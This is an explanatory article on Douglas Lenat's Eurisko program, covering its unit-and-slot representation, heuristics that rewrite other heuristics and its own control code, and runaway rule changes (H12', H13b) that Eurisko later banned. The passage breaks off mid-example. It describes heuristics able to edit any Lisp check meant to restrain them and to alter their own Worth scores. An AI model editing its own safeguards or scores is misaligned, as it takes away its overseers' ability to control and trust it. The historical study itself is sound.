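# Harmful self-modification in Eurisko and the protections Lenat added

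## How Eurisko worked and how its rules could change one another

Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") was a computer program that searched for new ideas in whatever subject its users gave it. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and developed it over the next six years. The program started with a stock of concepts about a subject and a set of heuristics, which are rules of thumb with conditions and actions that suggest what the program should try, judge or discard. It then ran, sometimes for hundreds of hours, making new concepts and keeping the useful ones. It could also make, alter and delete its own heuristics, which had access to the code that ran them. Some of these changes improved the program, but others left it with meaningless rules, broke it while it was running or corrupted the scores it kept, and Lenat had to find ways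 to limit the damage.

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO*, the third in a series on the nature of heuristics, gives the fullest description of the program. It covers eight areas in which he tried it: the design of fleets for a naval war game, elementary set theory and number theory, programming, simulated evolution, games in general, three-dimensional computer chips, heuristics themselves, and new ways of representing knowledge.

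### AM and the shortage of heuristics

Eurisko grew out of AM, the "Automated Mathematician", which Lenat wrote for his doctorate and described in a Stanford memo of July 1976 whose title presents mathematical discovery as a form of heuristic search (Lenat, 1976). He had already built a program that could only reconstruct one known piece of software, because he had given it only the knowledge needed for that task. He told the journalist George Johnson that he wanted the next program to have no target, and that mathematical research seemed the natural case. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) draws on that interview to describe AM and Eurisko in plain terms.

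AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a fixed body of 243 heuristics. It worked from an agenda of small proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, ranked by priority. Lenat (1982) describes one chain of tasks in *The Nature of Heuristics*. AM had to find examples of set equality, and one heuristic did this by running the definition of equality on random pairs of sets. This produced a few examples and hundreds of failures, since two random sets are seldom equal. That imbalance met the condition of a second heuristic, which added a task to the agenda to find generalisations of set equality. To carry out that task, a third heuristic removed one of the two places where the code defining equality called itself. Removing one call or the other gave two looser tests. One was true of any two collections with the same first element. The other was true of any two collections of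 the same length, and from there AM went on to numbers and arithmetic.

The cut was possible because AM, like the later Eurisko, was written in Lisp (Eurisko used the Interlisp dialect). A Lisp program is itself a list of symbols, so another Lisp program can take it apart, replace a piece and run the result.

Lenat judged 125 of AM's first 200 new concepts acceptable, a hit rate (the share of new products that turn out to be useful) of 62.5 per cent. He counted a concept as acceptable if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had found a non-trivial conjecture about it. Only 29 of the next 300 passed. Lenat's explanation was that AM had moved into number theory with only set-theory heuristics to guide it, and had begun to define such things as numbers that are both odd and even. To test this, he wrote one more heuristic by hand, which favoured conjectures linking a concept to the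 operations used in defining it, and ran the same stretch again. The number of good concepts fell slightly, from 29 to 27, but the number of poor ones fell from 271 to 220, so the hit rate rose from 9 to 11 per cent. Despite the small gain, Lenat concluded that AM would need a few tens of new heuristics to keep the rate up over the next few hundred concepts, and that any program exploring an open-ended subject would need new ones from time to time.

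Lenat planned for Eurisko to find new heuristics itself instead of having him continue to write them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown recall that adding the study of heuristics as one more field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward. It took years, and most of the early attempts produced rules that were useless or worse. AM's construction was also an obstacle. In *Overview of EURISKO*, an unfinished 1981 paper, Greiner, one of Lenat's collaborators at Stanford, points out that AM could not reason about its own internal functions, such as those that computed how interesting a concept was or processed the agenda, and so could not change them. Eurisko's builders therefore set out to put everything, including heuristics, in a form that the program could read and edit.

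### Units, slots and two kinds of Worth

That form was the unit, a record in which Eurisko stored one concept. A unit has slots, which are named fields, each holding one kind of information or a short piece of code. Lenat prints one in full from the war game Traveller, for which he entered 146 units by hand and whose 1981 and 1982 tournaments Eurisko's fleets won. It describes a weapon called the energy gun. Some of its slots were:

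| Slot | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | the classes to which energy guns belong |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | another unit, which records how well the gun hits at short and at long range |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | of nine weapons examined in one run, one was an energy gun |
| Worth | 100 (initially 500) | how useful energy guns are to a ship |
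| MyWorth | 400 (initially 500) | how useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | who or what made the unit |
| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile | Lenat made it by editing the unit for nuclear missiles |

The prefix "My" marked information about the unit as a data structure rather than about the thing the unit described. A slot called Creator would have held the name of the energy gun's inventor. MyCreator held the name of the person who typed the unit in or, if the program had made the unit, the name of the heuristic responsible.

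The EnergyGun unit has two value slots: Worth rates the gun as a weapon to put on a ship, and MyWorth rates the unit itself as something for Eurisko to reason with. Both run from 0 to 1000, and both began at 500. Many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Almost all ships soon did, the ships with energy guns kept losing, and Worth fell to 100. MyWorth fell only to 400. Eurisko had picked the unit as a candidate for modification and spent time trying to draw analogies between it and other weapons, but little came of the effort.

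For a heuristic, the two questions are nearly the same, because a heuristic is useful only for guiding the program. Lenat usually refers simply to a rule's Worth, which is a number. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred the applicable heuristic with the higher Worth, and a heuristic whose Worth kept falling could end up in an archive.

The units were built on RLL, short for "representation language language", which Russell Greiner, Greg Harris and Lenat had developed. A representation language is a notation for storing knowledge, together with the functions that fetch and change it. Ordinary representation languages have fixed conventions, but RLL stored its own conventions as units, so a user or Eurisko could change the language by editing them. Each kind of slot had such a unit. The one for IsA, which Lenat created in April 1979, records among other things that its entries must be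 units representing sets and that its inverse is the Examples slot. Whenever EnergyGun gained an entry under IsA, the unit named in that entry automatically gained EnergyGun under Examples. A user could create a new kind of slot by copying an existing slot's unit and changing the copy.

Keeping everything in this open form could make the system slow. Greiner's answer was that RLL kept several linked versions of a procedure, from readable rules to compiled code, and ran the fast version. An edit to the readable version invalidated the compiled one, and RLL recompiled it the next time something called it. Changes to a rule therefore took effect in the running system without anyone rebuilding it.

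### Three nested loops

Eurisko repeatedly picked something, worked on it and reviewed what happened, a pattern Lenat calls select, execute and post-mortem. The program used three nested versions of this pattern.

Eurisko's outermost loop chose a topic. Eight concepts initially served as topics, including Games, NumberTheory and DevicePhysics, and each had a slot containing its own agenda of tasks. AM had kept one central agenda. Lenat split it up because research in any field has dull stretches between bursts of discovery, and a program that moved on at the first dull stretch would make only superficial discoveries. Eurisko stayed with a topic for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of processor time. It assigned new tasks to agendas by following the links between units. For example, links led from Palindromes to its two generalisations, Numbers and SymmetricConstructs, and from these to the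 topics NumberTheory and Aesthetics, so a task about palindromes went on both topics' agendas. Heuristics could also divide an agenda or merge it with another. One heuristic tried to split an agenda into about three if it held more than four times the average number of tasks.

Within a topic, the middle loop chose a task. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it, and its rating depended on them. Reasons tend to become outdated while a task waits, and new ones seldom appear, so Eurisko re-evaluated the top task just before starting it. If the task now rated below the second one, Eurisko put it back in the list and tried the next. In the Traveller work, the unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so a general heuristic added a "find examples" task to the Games agenda. When that task eventually reached the top, Eurisko designed fleets and simulated battles between them.

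The innermost loop chose and ran heuristics for the task. Eurisko first gathered the heuristics attached to the concept in question or to any of its generalisations, which were far fewer than the total in the system. It set limits on time and memory, then assembled a rule interpreter, the procedure that sets the order in which these candidates are tested and run. There was little point in ordering only a few candidates, but if there were many, it might be worth running one quick test on all of them before looking closely at any. Heuristics also guided the choice of interpreter, and sometimes they assembled one that had not existed before.

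A heuristic had several slots for conditions and several for actions. The slot IfPotentiallyRelevant held a quick test that ruled out most cases, and IfTrulyRelevant held a slower, more exact one. If both tests succeeded, the interpreter ran the action slots, whose names begin with "Then". These might define new concepts, state a conjecture, propose further tasks or print something for the user. A single heuristic was supposed to take about a minute. Afterwards, Eurisko recorded the time and memory it had used and the units it had created.

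The program tried the candidates until it ran out or hit a limit, then reviewed the task: how many heuristics had succeeded, what resources they had used, and whether the task deserved another place on the agenda. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed, and raised the failed task's priority if those new tasks succeeded. Later it reviewed the topic as well. It stored the records from all these reviews in slots, where other heuristics could use them as conditions, for example by testing whether most attempts at some kind of task had been slow but productive.

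### Heuristics as material for other heuristics

A task in these loops could name a heuristic as its subject, just as it could name a number, a circuit or a ship's energy gun, because each heuristic was also a unit. Its conditions and actions were spread over its slots, and other slots held its Worth, its origin and its average running time. By 1982, more than a hundred different attributes of a heuristic had proved useful in running the program.

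Eurisko's rules could change one another in the ordinary course of its work. One heuristic proposed generalising any operator that had been used successfully many times. Lenat had in mind operators such as multiplication, but a heuristic is also an operator, since it takes concepts and produces new ones. A successful heuristic therefore met the condition, and the proposal to generalise it went on an agenda. Another rule marked for discarding anything that took a lot of time and produced little, and it also applied to rules, including itself.

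The direct purpose of some heuristics was to create others. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), the companion paper with worked examples, describes one that looked for two slots of a concept that could hold the same type of value. It then wrote a new heuristic recommending study of the case where the two values are equal. Applied to the unit for mathematical functions, it produced three heuristics. The first concerned functions whose two arguments are equal, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. The second recommended looking for a function's fixed points, the inputs that it returns unchanged. The third raised the interest of functions whose inputs and outputs are of the same kind. Lenat had earlier put the first of these into AM by hand. Its reappearance shows that the method could produce a good heuristic, though this one was not new to him.

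The same paper describes a case in which a heuristic improved the program by working on itself. The heuristic, which Lenat labels R26, compared two slots of a concept, one whose contents usually mattered and one whose contents usually did not. If the usually unimportant slot held the more interesting values for a particular concept, R26 created a variant with those values moved into the important slot. For example, the non-examples of composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) are more interesting than the examples, and making them the examples of a new concept gives the primes. R26 took a lot of computing time because it fired in a great many situations and generated a great deal of work each time. When Eurisko applied R26 to the unit for R26, the usually unimportant slot was the one for checking whether enough time was available, and the important one was IfPotentiallyRelevant. This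 produced a copy with an added condition that plenty of processor time must remain before the next task. The copy did better. Its Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

A metarule is a heuristic that can operate on other heuristics. At first Lenat declined to treat metarules as a separate class, and he states in the 1982 paper that Eurisko did not distinguish them in any way. His example was a very general rule for specialising something complicated by finding the component that used the most resources and replacing it with several more specialised versions. The rule applied equally to laboratory procedures, mathematical functions, schemes of representation and heuristics, including itself. With a separate class of metarules, someone would have had to write such advice twice. In the 1983 paper Lenat argued that a category should exist only if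 it brings some new ability, clarity or power, and he saw no such benefit in separating metarules.

Lenat writes that, "unfortunately for my philosophy," Eurisko had recently defined metarules, the rules that can sometimes operate on other rules, as a separate category. He says the reason was mainly aesthetic and mentions "co-identification", his term for making two roles coincide. Presumably a heuristic that favoured such coincidences had picked out the rules that were of the same kind as the things they worked on. Eurisko kept the distinction because it found a strong pattern in its records. A metarule usually took much longer to run on a rule than on a concept from the subject matter. Lenat thought this obvious in hindsight, since one can test a new kind of number by looking at some numbers, but testing a new heuristic may require letting it create a dozen concepts and then testing each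 of them. In the mathematical work, Eurisko rarely tried to produce new heuristics or new kinds of slot, yet these attempts took up about a quarter of the running time.

The new class was added for reasons unrelated to safety. It gave metarules a name and a place in the hierarchy of units but did not change what they could do. Lenat notes that each metarule could still run at both levels.

### What a heuristic could reach

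A heuristic could read and change any slot of another heuristic, using the same operations that it used on any unit. These slots included Worth and MyCreator, which recorded who deserved credit for a unit. The program stored values by calling a function named PUT, and the only extra information Lenat wanted from a caller was how the new value was justified, such as how precise the figures behind it were. This guarded against careless arithmetic but did not stop a rule from storing the wrong value in the correct slot.

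Eurisko could also modify the three loops, because it represented its control procedure as a set of units. Lenat designed it this way so that the program could modify its own control code, though whenever it did, the result was always bugs. An edit could be as small as changing a "less than" sign to "greater than" in the unit that picks the next task, which in Greiner's example would make the agenda run its least interesting task first. Greiner's paper mixes description with plans, and it reports that in early 1981 the user was still making almost all the significant changes of this sort.

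The remaining layer was Lisp. Lenat had represented 200 of the most common Interlisp functions as units, together with about half of the functions that made up Eurisko and every kind of slot. He had hoped to have a unit for every function the program used. He describes the heuristics as having full access to Eurisko's code. The units gave them descriptions to reason with, but a Lisp function is a list that another program can edit whether or not a unit describes it. The heuristics could therefore edit any check that Lenat wrote in ordinary Lisp, just as they could edit the rules it was meant to restrain.

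## Why most changes to rules produced nonsense, and how smaller slots helped

The most common failure in Eurisko was a mutation that turned a working heuristic into a meaningless one. A mutation is a change that a general operator, such as generalise, specialise or combine, makes to a unit or a piece of code. These operators had produced good mathematical concepts in AM, and in 1976 Lenat assumed that they would also produce good heuristics. To understand why they didn't, he had to work out why they had worked in AM.

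### Short Lisp tests in AM

AM defined each concept by a Lisp test that returned true for examples of the concept and false for everything else. Lenat gives the test for a set of sets:

```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The expression (Defn Set) fetches the definition of a set. The first line applies that definition to the candidate s, and the second applies it to every element of s, so s passes if it is a set that contains only sets. To generalise the concept, AM could replace Set with List, which gave a test for lists that contain only lists. AM then assumed, correctly in this case, that the new test defined a broader concept related to the old one. It created a record for the new concept and might later look for examples. Changing only one of the two names would also have given a usable concept, either lists of sets or sets of lists.

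AM edited the symbols first and determined afterwards what the result described. Lenat concluded that the program had really been exploring the space of small Lisp tests, and that it did well because so many of those tests define useful mathematical concepts. He credited this to the people behind Lisp, including its designer, John McCarthy, and the logician Alonzo Church. Common mathematical functions are very short when written in Lisp, so a program that edits short expressions almost blindly will often produce them.

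This advantage faded as AM built new concepts out of earlier ones. The new concepts' definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same operators no longer gave good results. Lenat had originally blamed the fall in AM's hit rate on its lack of heuristics for number theory, but the longer definitions could also explain it. The small gain from his hand-written heuristic fits this second explanation at least as well, although a single added rule is weak evidence either way.

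Lenat later listed four things that could have helped AM: new operators, which seldom turn up; new heuristics to guide the existing operators; a new set of slots or programming primitives that would make the definitions short again; and a human expert working with the program. By 1983 he thought the last two were the most powerful, though some fields had no experts to help. But his original goal for Eurisko was to find new heuristics, and he did not consider changing the slots until 1979.

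### Page-long conditions and actions

Eurisko's early heuristics were units that held almost everything important in two slots, IF and THEN, each containing a single block of Lisp. The blocks averaged about 60 lines, and many were longer than a page. When Lenat applied the heuristics that had worked on mathematical concepts to one another, the results were repeatedly terrible.

The length of the blocks was part of the trouble. Lenat describes a mismatch of "granularity" because the operators are good at changing two lines of code, but the representation uses enormous blocks. AM's definitions were also easier to change because they were tests, and an edited test still defines some set of objects if it runs at all. The steps in the THEN part of a rule, however, depend on one another. Suppose that one step collects candidates, the next tests them, and a third creates units for those that pass.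 Deleting the first step leaves the others with nothing to work on, and swapping the second and third creates units for untested candidates. An operator that treats the whole block as a list of symbols cannot distinguish these edits from harmless ones.

Either the operators or the representation had to change. Operators such as compose, repeat and weaken were nearly the same in every field, so Lenat decided to change mainly the representation. He notes that Saul Amarel, in a 1968 paper on representing problems of reasoning about actions, had predicted both the problem and the solution remarkably well.

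### Splitting IF and THEN into specialised slots

Lenat and his colleagues looked through the IF and THEN blocks for code that many rules had in common. Many rules, for example, called PRINT near the very end of their run. They defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands into it from the THEN blocks. The entries in this slot could be shorter than the original commands because the slot's definition held the details they shared.

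The group repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained and every piece of a rule belonged to a specialised slot. A new piece that did not fit any of these slots was a sign that the system needed another. The average amount of Lisp in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and according to Lenat the old operators again began to produce a high percentage of good rules.

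Smaller pieces helped because each slot limited what its contents could be. Lenat's example is the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, where every entry was a series of calls to routines that create units and fill in their initial values. An entry usually made each new unit by copying an old one with some changes, and it should take about ten seconds per unit. Eurisko could therefore replace an entry with one from the same slot of another rule, and the new entry would still have the right form. The heuristic R26 improved itself through an edit of this kind, moving a check on available time from one small slot to another. In the old form, that check would have been an unmarked part of a block of Lisp.

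Some evidence for the value of slots comes from Eurisko's work on Lisp programs. Its changes to functions were almost always meaningful when someone had already coded the functions as units, and almost never when the functions were large undivided pieces of Lisp. This is close to a comparison of the two forms, but Lenat did not test the same functions in both forms and count the results. Nor does he give a hit rate for heuristics before or after the change. The 60 and the 3 measure the code, while the claims about the quality of the new rules rest on his judgement.

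Splitting the code into smaller slots made it much more likely that an edited rule would have a definite meaning, but Eurisko still had to find out whether the rule was any good. For example, it generalised a rule called H12 by changing an AND to an OR, and the change brought no benefit.

### How Eurisko added slots of its own

A set of slots that suited one field could become too coarse for the next, so Eurisko had heuristics for adding new slots. One of them proposed looking for more specialised versions of a slot when the units that used it had, on average, three times as many entries in it as was usual across all slots.

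This happened in the work on three-dimensional chips. The Parts slot had held only a few entries per unit until devices appeared with dozens and sometimes hundreds of parts. The heuristic put a task on the agenda to specialise Parts. When Eurisko reached the task, another heuristic suggested ways of grouping the entries, such as by how the program used them or by their written format. Grouping by format worked because gates, wires and doped regions (areas of the chip with added impurities) each had a recognisable one. From then on, a device had separate slots for these instead of an explicit Parts slot. Eurisko later proposed splitting the slot for a device's terminals as well.

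A new slot was useful only if the existing heuristics could work with it. Eurisko recorded each new slot as a specialisation of an older one, so rules that dealt with the older slot could be adapted to the new one. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat says Eurisko rarely defined new slots, but he considered this one of the most important things it could do in the long run. He expected that without new slots the program would eventually start to thrash, using up its time without making progress.

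### What the mathematics run produced

Lenat first applied Eurisko to elementary mathematics, which allows some comparison with AM. Eurisko started with the same concepts of finite set theory as AM, but it had 50 heuristics instead of 243. These 50 covered most of what AM's heuristics did. Lenat had developed the shorter set with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, in an effort that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978.

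Eurisko spent about half its time usefully, mostly on rediscovering what AM had found. Of the rest, about half went into awful concepts and half into attempts to make new heuristics and kinds of slot. It was given about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, ran for some 500 hours, and considered another thousand concepts. It judged 200 of these thousand interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

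Two hundred in a thousand is 20 per cent, between AM's early and late rates, but the comparison is loose because Lenat judged the two programs' products by different standards. He does not say how many heuristics Eurisko tried in order to get the eleven good ones. If the usual division of time held throughout the run, the work on heuristics and slots took about 125 hours, or roughly seven hours for each of the eighteen successes.

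One of the new heuristics advised looking for a fast algorithm for any inverse function that the program was going to use even once. Eurisko derived it from cases such as multiplication, which was quick, and its inverse, finding all the ways to factorise a number, which was slow. Lenat thought the program would have run better with this rule from the start. But the rule is advice about computing in general, and he writes that "sadly" the run gave no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggests that mathematicians may have worked over the field for so long that shallow methods had little left to find, or that he may have organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way. If the second reason is right, the representation was again at fault.

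Four of the seven new slots applied only to heuristics. Three of these, If-Constant, If-Identity and If-Unchanged, were conditions. Eurisko needed them because so many of the functions it made were closely related to a constant function, to the identity function (which returns its input unchanged), or to the function it had started from. The fourth, Then-Conjecture, was an action slot. Eurisko then defined two more slots to record how often it had run a rule's conjecture code and how often that code had signalled an error and stopped the rule. These records linked a failure to one part of a rule, whereas records for a single THEN block would have shown only that the whole rule had failed.

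### Duplicates of existing concepts

Slots like If-Unchanged dealt with one form of a wider problem. Many of the concepts Eurisko produced were equivalent to ones it already had. These duplicates were meaningful, but if Eurisko failed to recognise one, it could spend hours exploring a concept it had already studied. The same problem arose when a user typed in a concept that Eurisko already had under another name.

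To catch duplicates, Eurisko compared the slots that defined a concept, which Lenat calls "criterial", and ignored incidental ones such as the date of creation. Each defining slot had its own method of comparison. If a definition was a set of conditions joined by AND, the matcher ignored their order and compared them one by one. If a slot contained a procedure, the matcher could run the old and new versions on test inputs to see whether their answers agreed. The quick check found likely matches, which Eurisko could examine in detail later.

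Agreement on a few inputs does not prove that two procedures are the same. Lenat did not claim to have solved the general problem of finding related concepts, only that the check was working satisfactorily in practice. The check, too, depended on the division into slots, because the program could choose a suitable comparison only if it had information about the kind of code involved.

### Whether the program or its language improved

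Lenat and Brown explained both programs mainly in terms of representation. AM had done well because small changes to the form of a Lisp definition usually gave a meaningful change in the mathematics. Eurisko began to do well once its builders had created a language in which small changes to heuristics were usually meaningful too. Lenat and Brown also ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that such programs discover. This raises the awkward question of whether Eurisko learned to change rules sensibly, or whether Lenat built a language in which even clumsy changes usually produce sensible rules.

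Most of the evidence suggests that the improvement came from the language, since the same operators began to succeed when applied to smaller pieces of code. By Lenat's account, the pieces became smaller mainly through changes he and his colleagues made over several years, including the ThenFinallyPrint slot. He compares the result to how McCarthy built mathematical ideas into Lisp, and says that it came about "partly by design and partly by evolution". He also considers a suitable representation more important than discovering new heuristics, and doubts that even good guidance could make a program work if its operators and representation are badly matched.

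Eurisko itself split Parts, defined the four slots for heuristics in the mathematics run, and learned some rules about which edits to avoid. Four slots are a small share of the more than a hundred attributes of a heuristic in use by 1982, but they show that the program could extend the language as its builders had. It did so with rules that people had written for the purpose, starting from a vocabulary that people had already divided up.

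It is less clear whether the explanation is right for AM. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, complained in a message to an AI mailing list (*Lenat's AM program*, 1987) that nobody had rigorously tested any account of AM's success. He counted three accounts from Lenat and his co-authors. Lenat credited the heuristics in his dissertation, Lenat and Brown credited the representation, and Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in a 1987 paper, blamed the programs' limits on their lack of a vast stock of common knowledge. Dietterich preferred a simpler explanation, which he was then testing. He thought AM's operators for creating concepts generated a space full of interesting mathematics, and that a brute-force search with the same operators would have found it with a tolerable amount of extra computation.

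Dietterich also disputes Lenat's claim that AM typically modified and combined the Lisp tests. He says that AM very rarely used mutation operators, so any other representation would have served as well. He points to *Functional transformations in AI discovery systems*, a 1987 technical report in which Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, described another set of operators. Applied by brute force, these operators rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including addition, multiplication and logarithms, without ever changing the internal representation of the concepts they started from.

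Shen's result shows that a program can reach much of AM's arithmetic without editing Lisp definitions. It does not show how AM reached it, and it is weaker evidence against Lenat's explanation of the trouble with heuristics. The length of a concept's code doesn't affect operators that leave the inside of the concept unchanged, but Eurisko's operators did change the inside of rules, so the layout of the code could determine whether a change made sense. Lenat had said that the density of good concepts depends on the operators and the representation together. He also acknowledged that his general conclusions about discovery programs came from AM and Eurisko, so using them to explain those two programs was circular, and that only future work could test them.

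### Haase's requirement that concepts remain usable

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the question while building Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) calls Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. He uses "tightness" to mean a close fit between an expression's form and its meaning, and points out that initial tightness is not enough because a discovery program keeps adding to the language in which it searches. AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from what it started with, and its operation for finding divisors was five edits away, so an exhaustive search would have reached both. Haase considers AM's real achievement to be defining concepts such as numbers and primes, which made later discoveries possible and marked some of them as interesting.

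*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) later described the requirement as closure, meaning that the concepts a program forms must be usable as inputs to the same process that formed them. Without closure, the starting concepts limit the number of possible discoveries. For example, an operator that takes two inputs can make at most 13,225 ordered combinations from AM's 115 starting concepts.

Some of AM's heuristics met the requirement. One looked for concepts that shared some examples and defined the overlap as a new concept. AM had noticed that some factorisations were pairs, so it defined the set of factorisations that were pairs. The numbers that gave them were the primes. Another restricted an operation to an interesting part of its inputs. It led AM from addition to sums of primes, and so to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Each heuristic produced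 an ordinary concept or operation to which the same heuristic could apply again.

Haase's example of failure is the step that produced numbers in AM. An operation called CANONIZE took two tests for comparing collections, one for equal length and a stricter one for equality. It looked for a way to convert collections so that any two of the same length would become equal, and found that it could replace every element with the symbol T. Any collection of three things became T T T, and Lenat named the collections of Ts "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of grouping, which came from simple changes to a list such as reordering or deleting its elements. Once the elements were all the same, it had nothing left to work on. AM used it only once, and Haase argues that heuristics like this contributed significantly to the program's eventual failure.

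His own version made the groups themselves into concepts, such as the class of all five-element lists, so that later steps could compare and combine them. In 1987 he still only expected this to lead Cyrano to ideas such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. His case for closure therefore rested mainly on his analysis of AM.

Eurisko's rules needed the same property. A new heuristic with three lines in each slot could itself be changed, but if every round of changes added a few lines, the slots would grow long, as AM's definitions had. Lenat's solution was to have Eurisko's own heuristics detect this and divide the slots again. Haase doubted this solution, because the only measure of whether the representation still suited the operators was the heuristics' overall performance. He thought Eurisko had eventually moved towards his own approach, which used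 general rules for forming concepts, designed so that their products stayed usable. He still thought heuristics that revise other heuristics were important, because a process that can continue indefinitely may go through long stretches of useless work. Lenat's figures do not show how many of the eleven heuristics from the mathematics run descended from other new ones, so they do not settle whether Eurisko could have kept its rules usable over many generations.

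## Rules made too general to be useful

A sensible change to a rule could still leave Eurisko worse off. This happened when Eurisko generalised H12, a heuristic it had used many times, by changing one of the two slots that decided whether the rule should run. Lenat does not say what H12 was for.

### The two-stage relevance test

Eurisko ran a rule's slower test, in IfTrulyRelevant, only if the rule passed the quick test in IfPotentiallyRelevant. In his 1982 paper, Lenat prints a heuristic for generalising predicates (functions that return true or false) that seldom return true. Its quick test checks whether Eurisko has just finished a task involving a predicate. Its slow test uses the records of past runs to check whether that predicate returns true less than 5 per cent as often as the average predicate.

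The quick test can safely let through a few unsuitable tasks, because the slow test will reject them. But if the quick test lets nearly everything through, it no longer saves time.

### The altered copy of H12

Because H12 had succeeded so often, Eurisko scheduled a task to generalise it. When it reached the task, several heuristics produced generalised copies of H12. One heuristic found that AND joined the conditions in H12's quick test and made a copy that used OR instead, which Lenat calls H12′.

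This edit can greatly increase the time spent checking a rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quick test has three independent conditions, each true on 20 per cent of tasks. With AND, the test succeeds on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of tasks. With OR, it fails only when all three conditions are false, on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent, of tasks, so it succeeds on 48.8 per cent. Over a thousand tasks, Eurisko would run the slow test 488 times instead of 8. If the slow test takes twenty times as long as the quick one, the total checking time rises about ninefold.

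H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 did. But its slow test was unchanged and accepted no more tasks, so the copy did no work that H12 would not have done.

The change could still have been worthwhile if the new quick test had been faster. Lisp stops evaluating an AND at the first false condition and an OR at the first true one, so OR is quicker when the conditions are usually true. In the example they are usually false, so Lisp checks an average of 2.44 conditions for OR and 1.24 for AND. Lenat reports that the test in H12′ was not noticeably faster than the original. Eurisko detected from its records that the change had not helped, and deleted the copy.

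### The restraining rules

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have stopped H12′ from surviving if it had existed earlier. Lenat describes three:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Each of these rules generalises from a single failure, so it could be too general. The third would also prevent useful changes to things other than heuristics. For example, it would stop Eurisko from changing the definition "numbers that are both even and square" to "numbers that are either even or square".

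Lenat says that most of the new rules were expected to be wrong, or at least extreme. Eurisko therefore gave each rule only some chance of being obeyed and kept detailed records of how the rule performed. Although Lenat does not mention it, the chance of disobeying a ban also let Eurisko test whether the ban was justified, because always obeying it would have prevented Eurisko from ever making the forbidden change again. In the end, Eurisko kept the ban on replacing AND with OR and a variant of the ban on generalising IfPotentiallyRelevant.

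Eurisko made this repair without Lenat writing a new rule for it. The restraining rules were ordinary heuristics, so other heuristics could edit or delete them, unlike the small protected meta-level Lenat eventually wrote. They also applied only to changes like the one that had already failed.

### A copy that flooded the agenda

The 1982 paper describes a similar but more harmful change. A heuristic that Lenat labels H13 proposed making more specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. Its quick test checked that the task was to specialise a concept and that Eurisko had not yet chosen which slot to specialise, so H13 stopped applying once Eurisko had chosen one.

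When generalising H13, Eurisko randomly selected its IfPotentiallyRelevant slot and replaced AND with TheFirstOf, an operator that kept the first condition and ignored the second. The copy, H13b, continued to fire after Eurisko had chosen a slot, producing a continuous stream of new tasks that led to new concepts. Another heuristic eventually detected the sudden influx of uninvestigated concepts with no examples. It destroyed H13b and wrote a few rules to prevent a repeat. One of these, H17, received a high Worth and prohibited replacing AND with anything else when modifying the If part of a heuristic. Lenat calls H17 completely new, but adds that Eurisko built it from existing templates.

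H12′ and H13b may come from two accounts of the same event. In both, Eurisko generalises a successful rule by changing an AND in the same slot, deletes the result and keeps a ban on such changes. But the replacement operators differ, as do the effects: H12′ did no new work, while H13b did far too much. The labels can't show whether the events were the same, because the H numbers in the 1982 paper follow the order of its examples. That paper also lists a rule against changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions, giving infinite loops and Lisp errors as the reason, but it does not describe a case.

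There are therefore at most two detailed cases of a heuristic whose conditions became too general. H12′ wasted some time until Eurisko's bookkeeping exposed it, so "runaway" would be the wrong word for it. The word fits H13b better, at least until the other heuristic took effect. Lenat calls the H13b case "one of the disastrous explosions" of worthless concepts, which implies that there were others, but he does not describe them. He also does not report a rule that became steadily more general as Eurisko repeatedly rewrote it.

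In both cases the fault was obvious from the program's records. A rule that was only slightly too general would have been harder to catch, because its failures would have looked much like the ordinary failures of a useful heuristic.

Lenat did measure the effect of keeping H17 together with three other rules that Eurisko had written. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so it had once applied to itself and produced 298 specialised versions. Lenat restarted the program with the four new rules in place and compared the results:

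| Specialised versions of H13 | First run | With the four new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| Would almost never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The whole run took 75 tasks instead of 500, and 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. Most of the reduction came from Eurisko no longer making harmless but useless rules. Four of the five harmful rules remained, and Lenat said that only a person writing new rules against them could stop them. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of H17. Of the three other rules, two limited which slots Eurisko would specialise and one removed duplicates, so these three may account for most of the difference.

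### Dropping conditions from Lisp code

Eurisko met a related problem when it worked on Lisp functions. One of its ways to generalise a predicate was to remove one or two of the conditions joined by AND. This often caused errors when the program ran the new version, because some conditions made it safe to evaluate the ones after them. Here is an invented predicate for numbers above ten:

```
(AND (NUMBERP x)
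     (GREATERP x 10))
```

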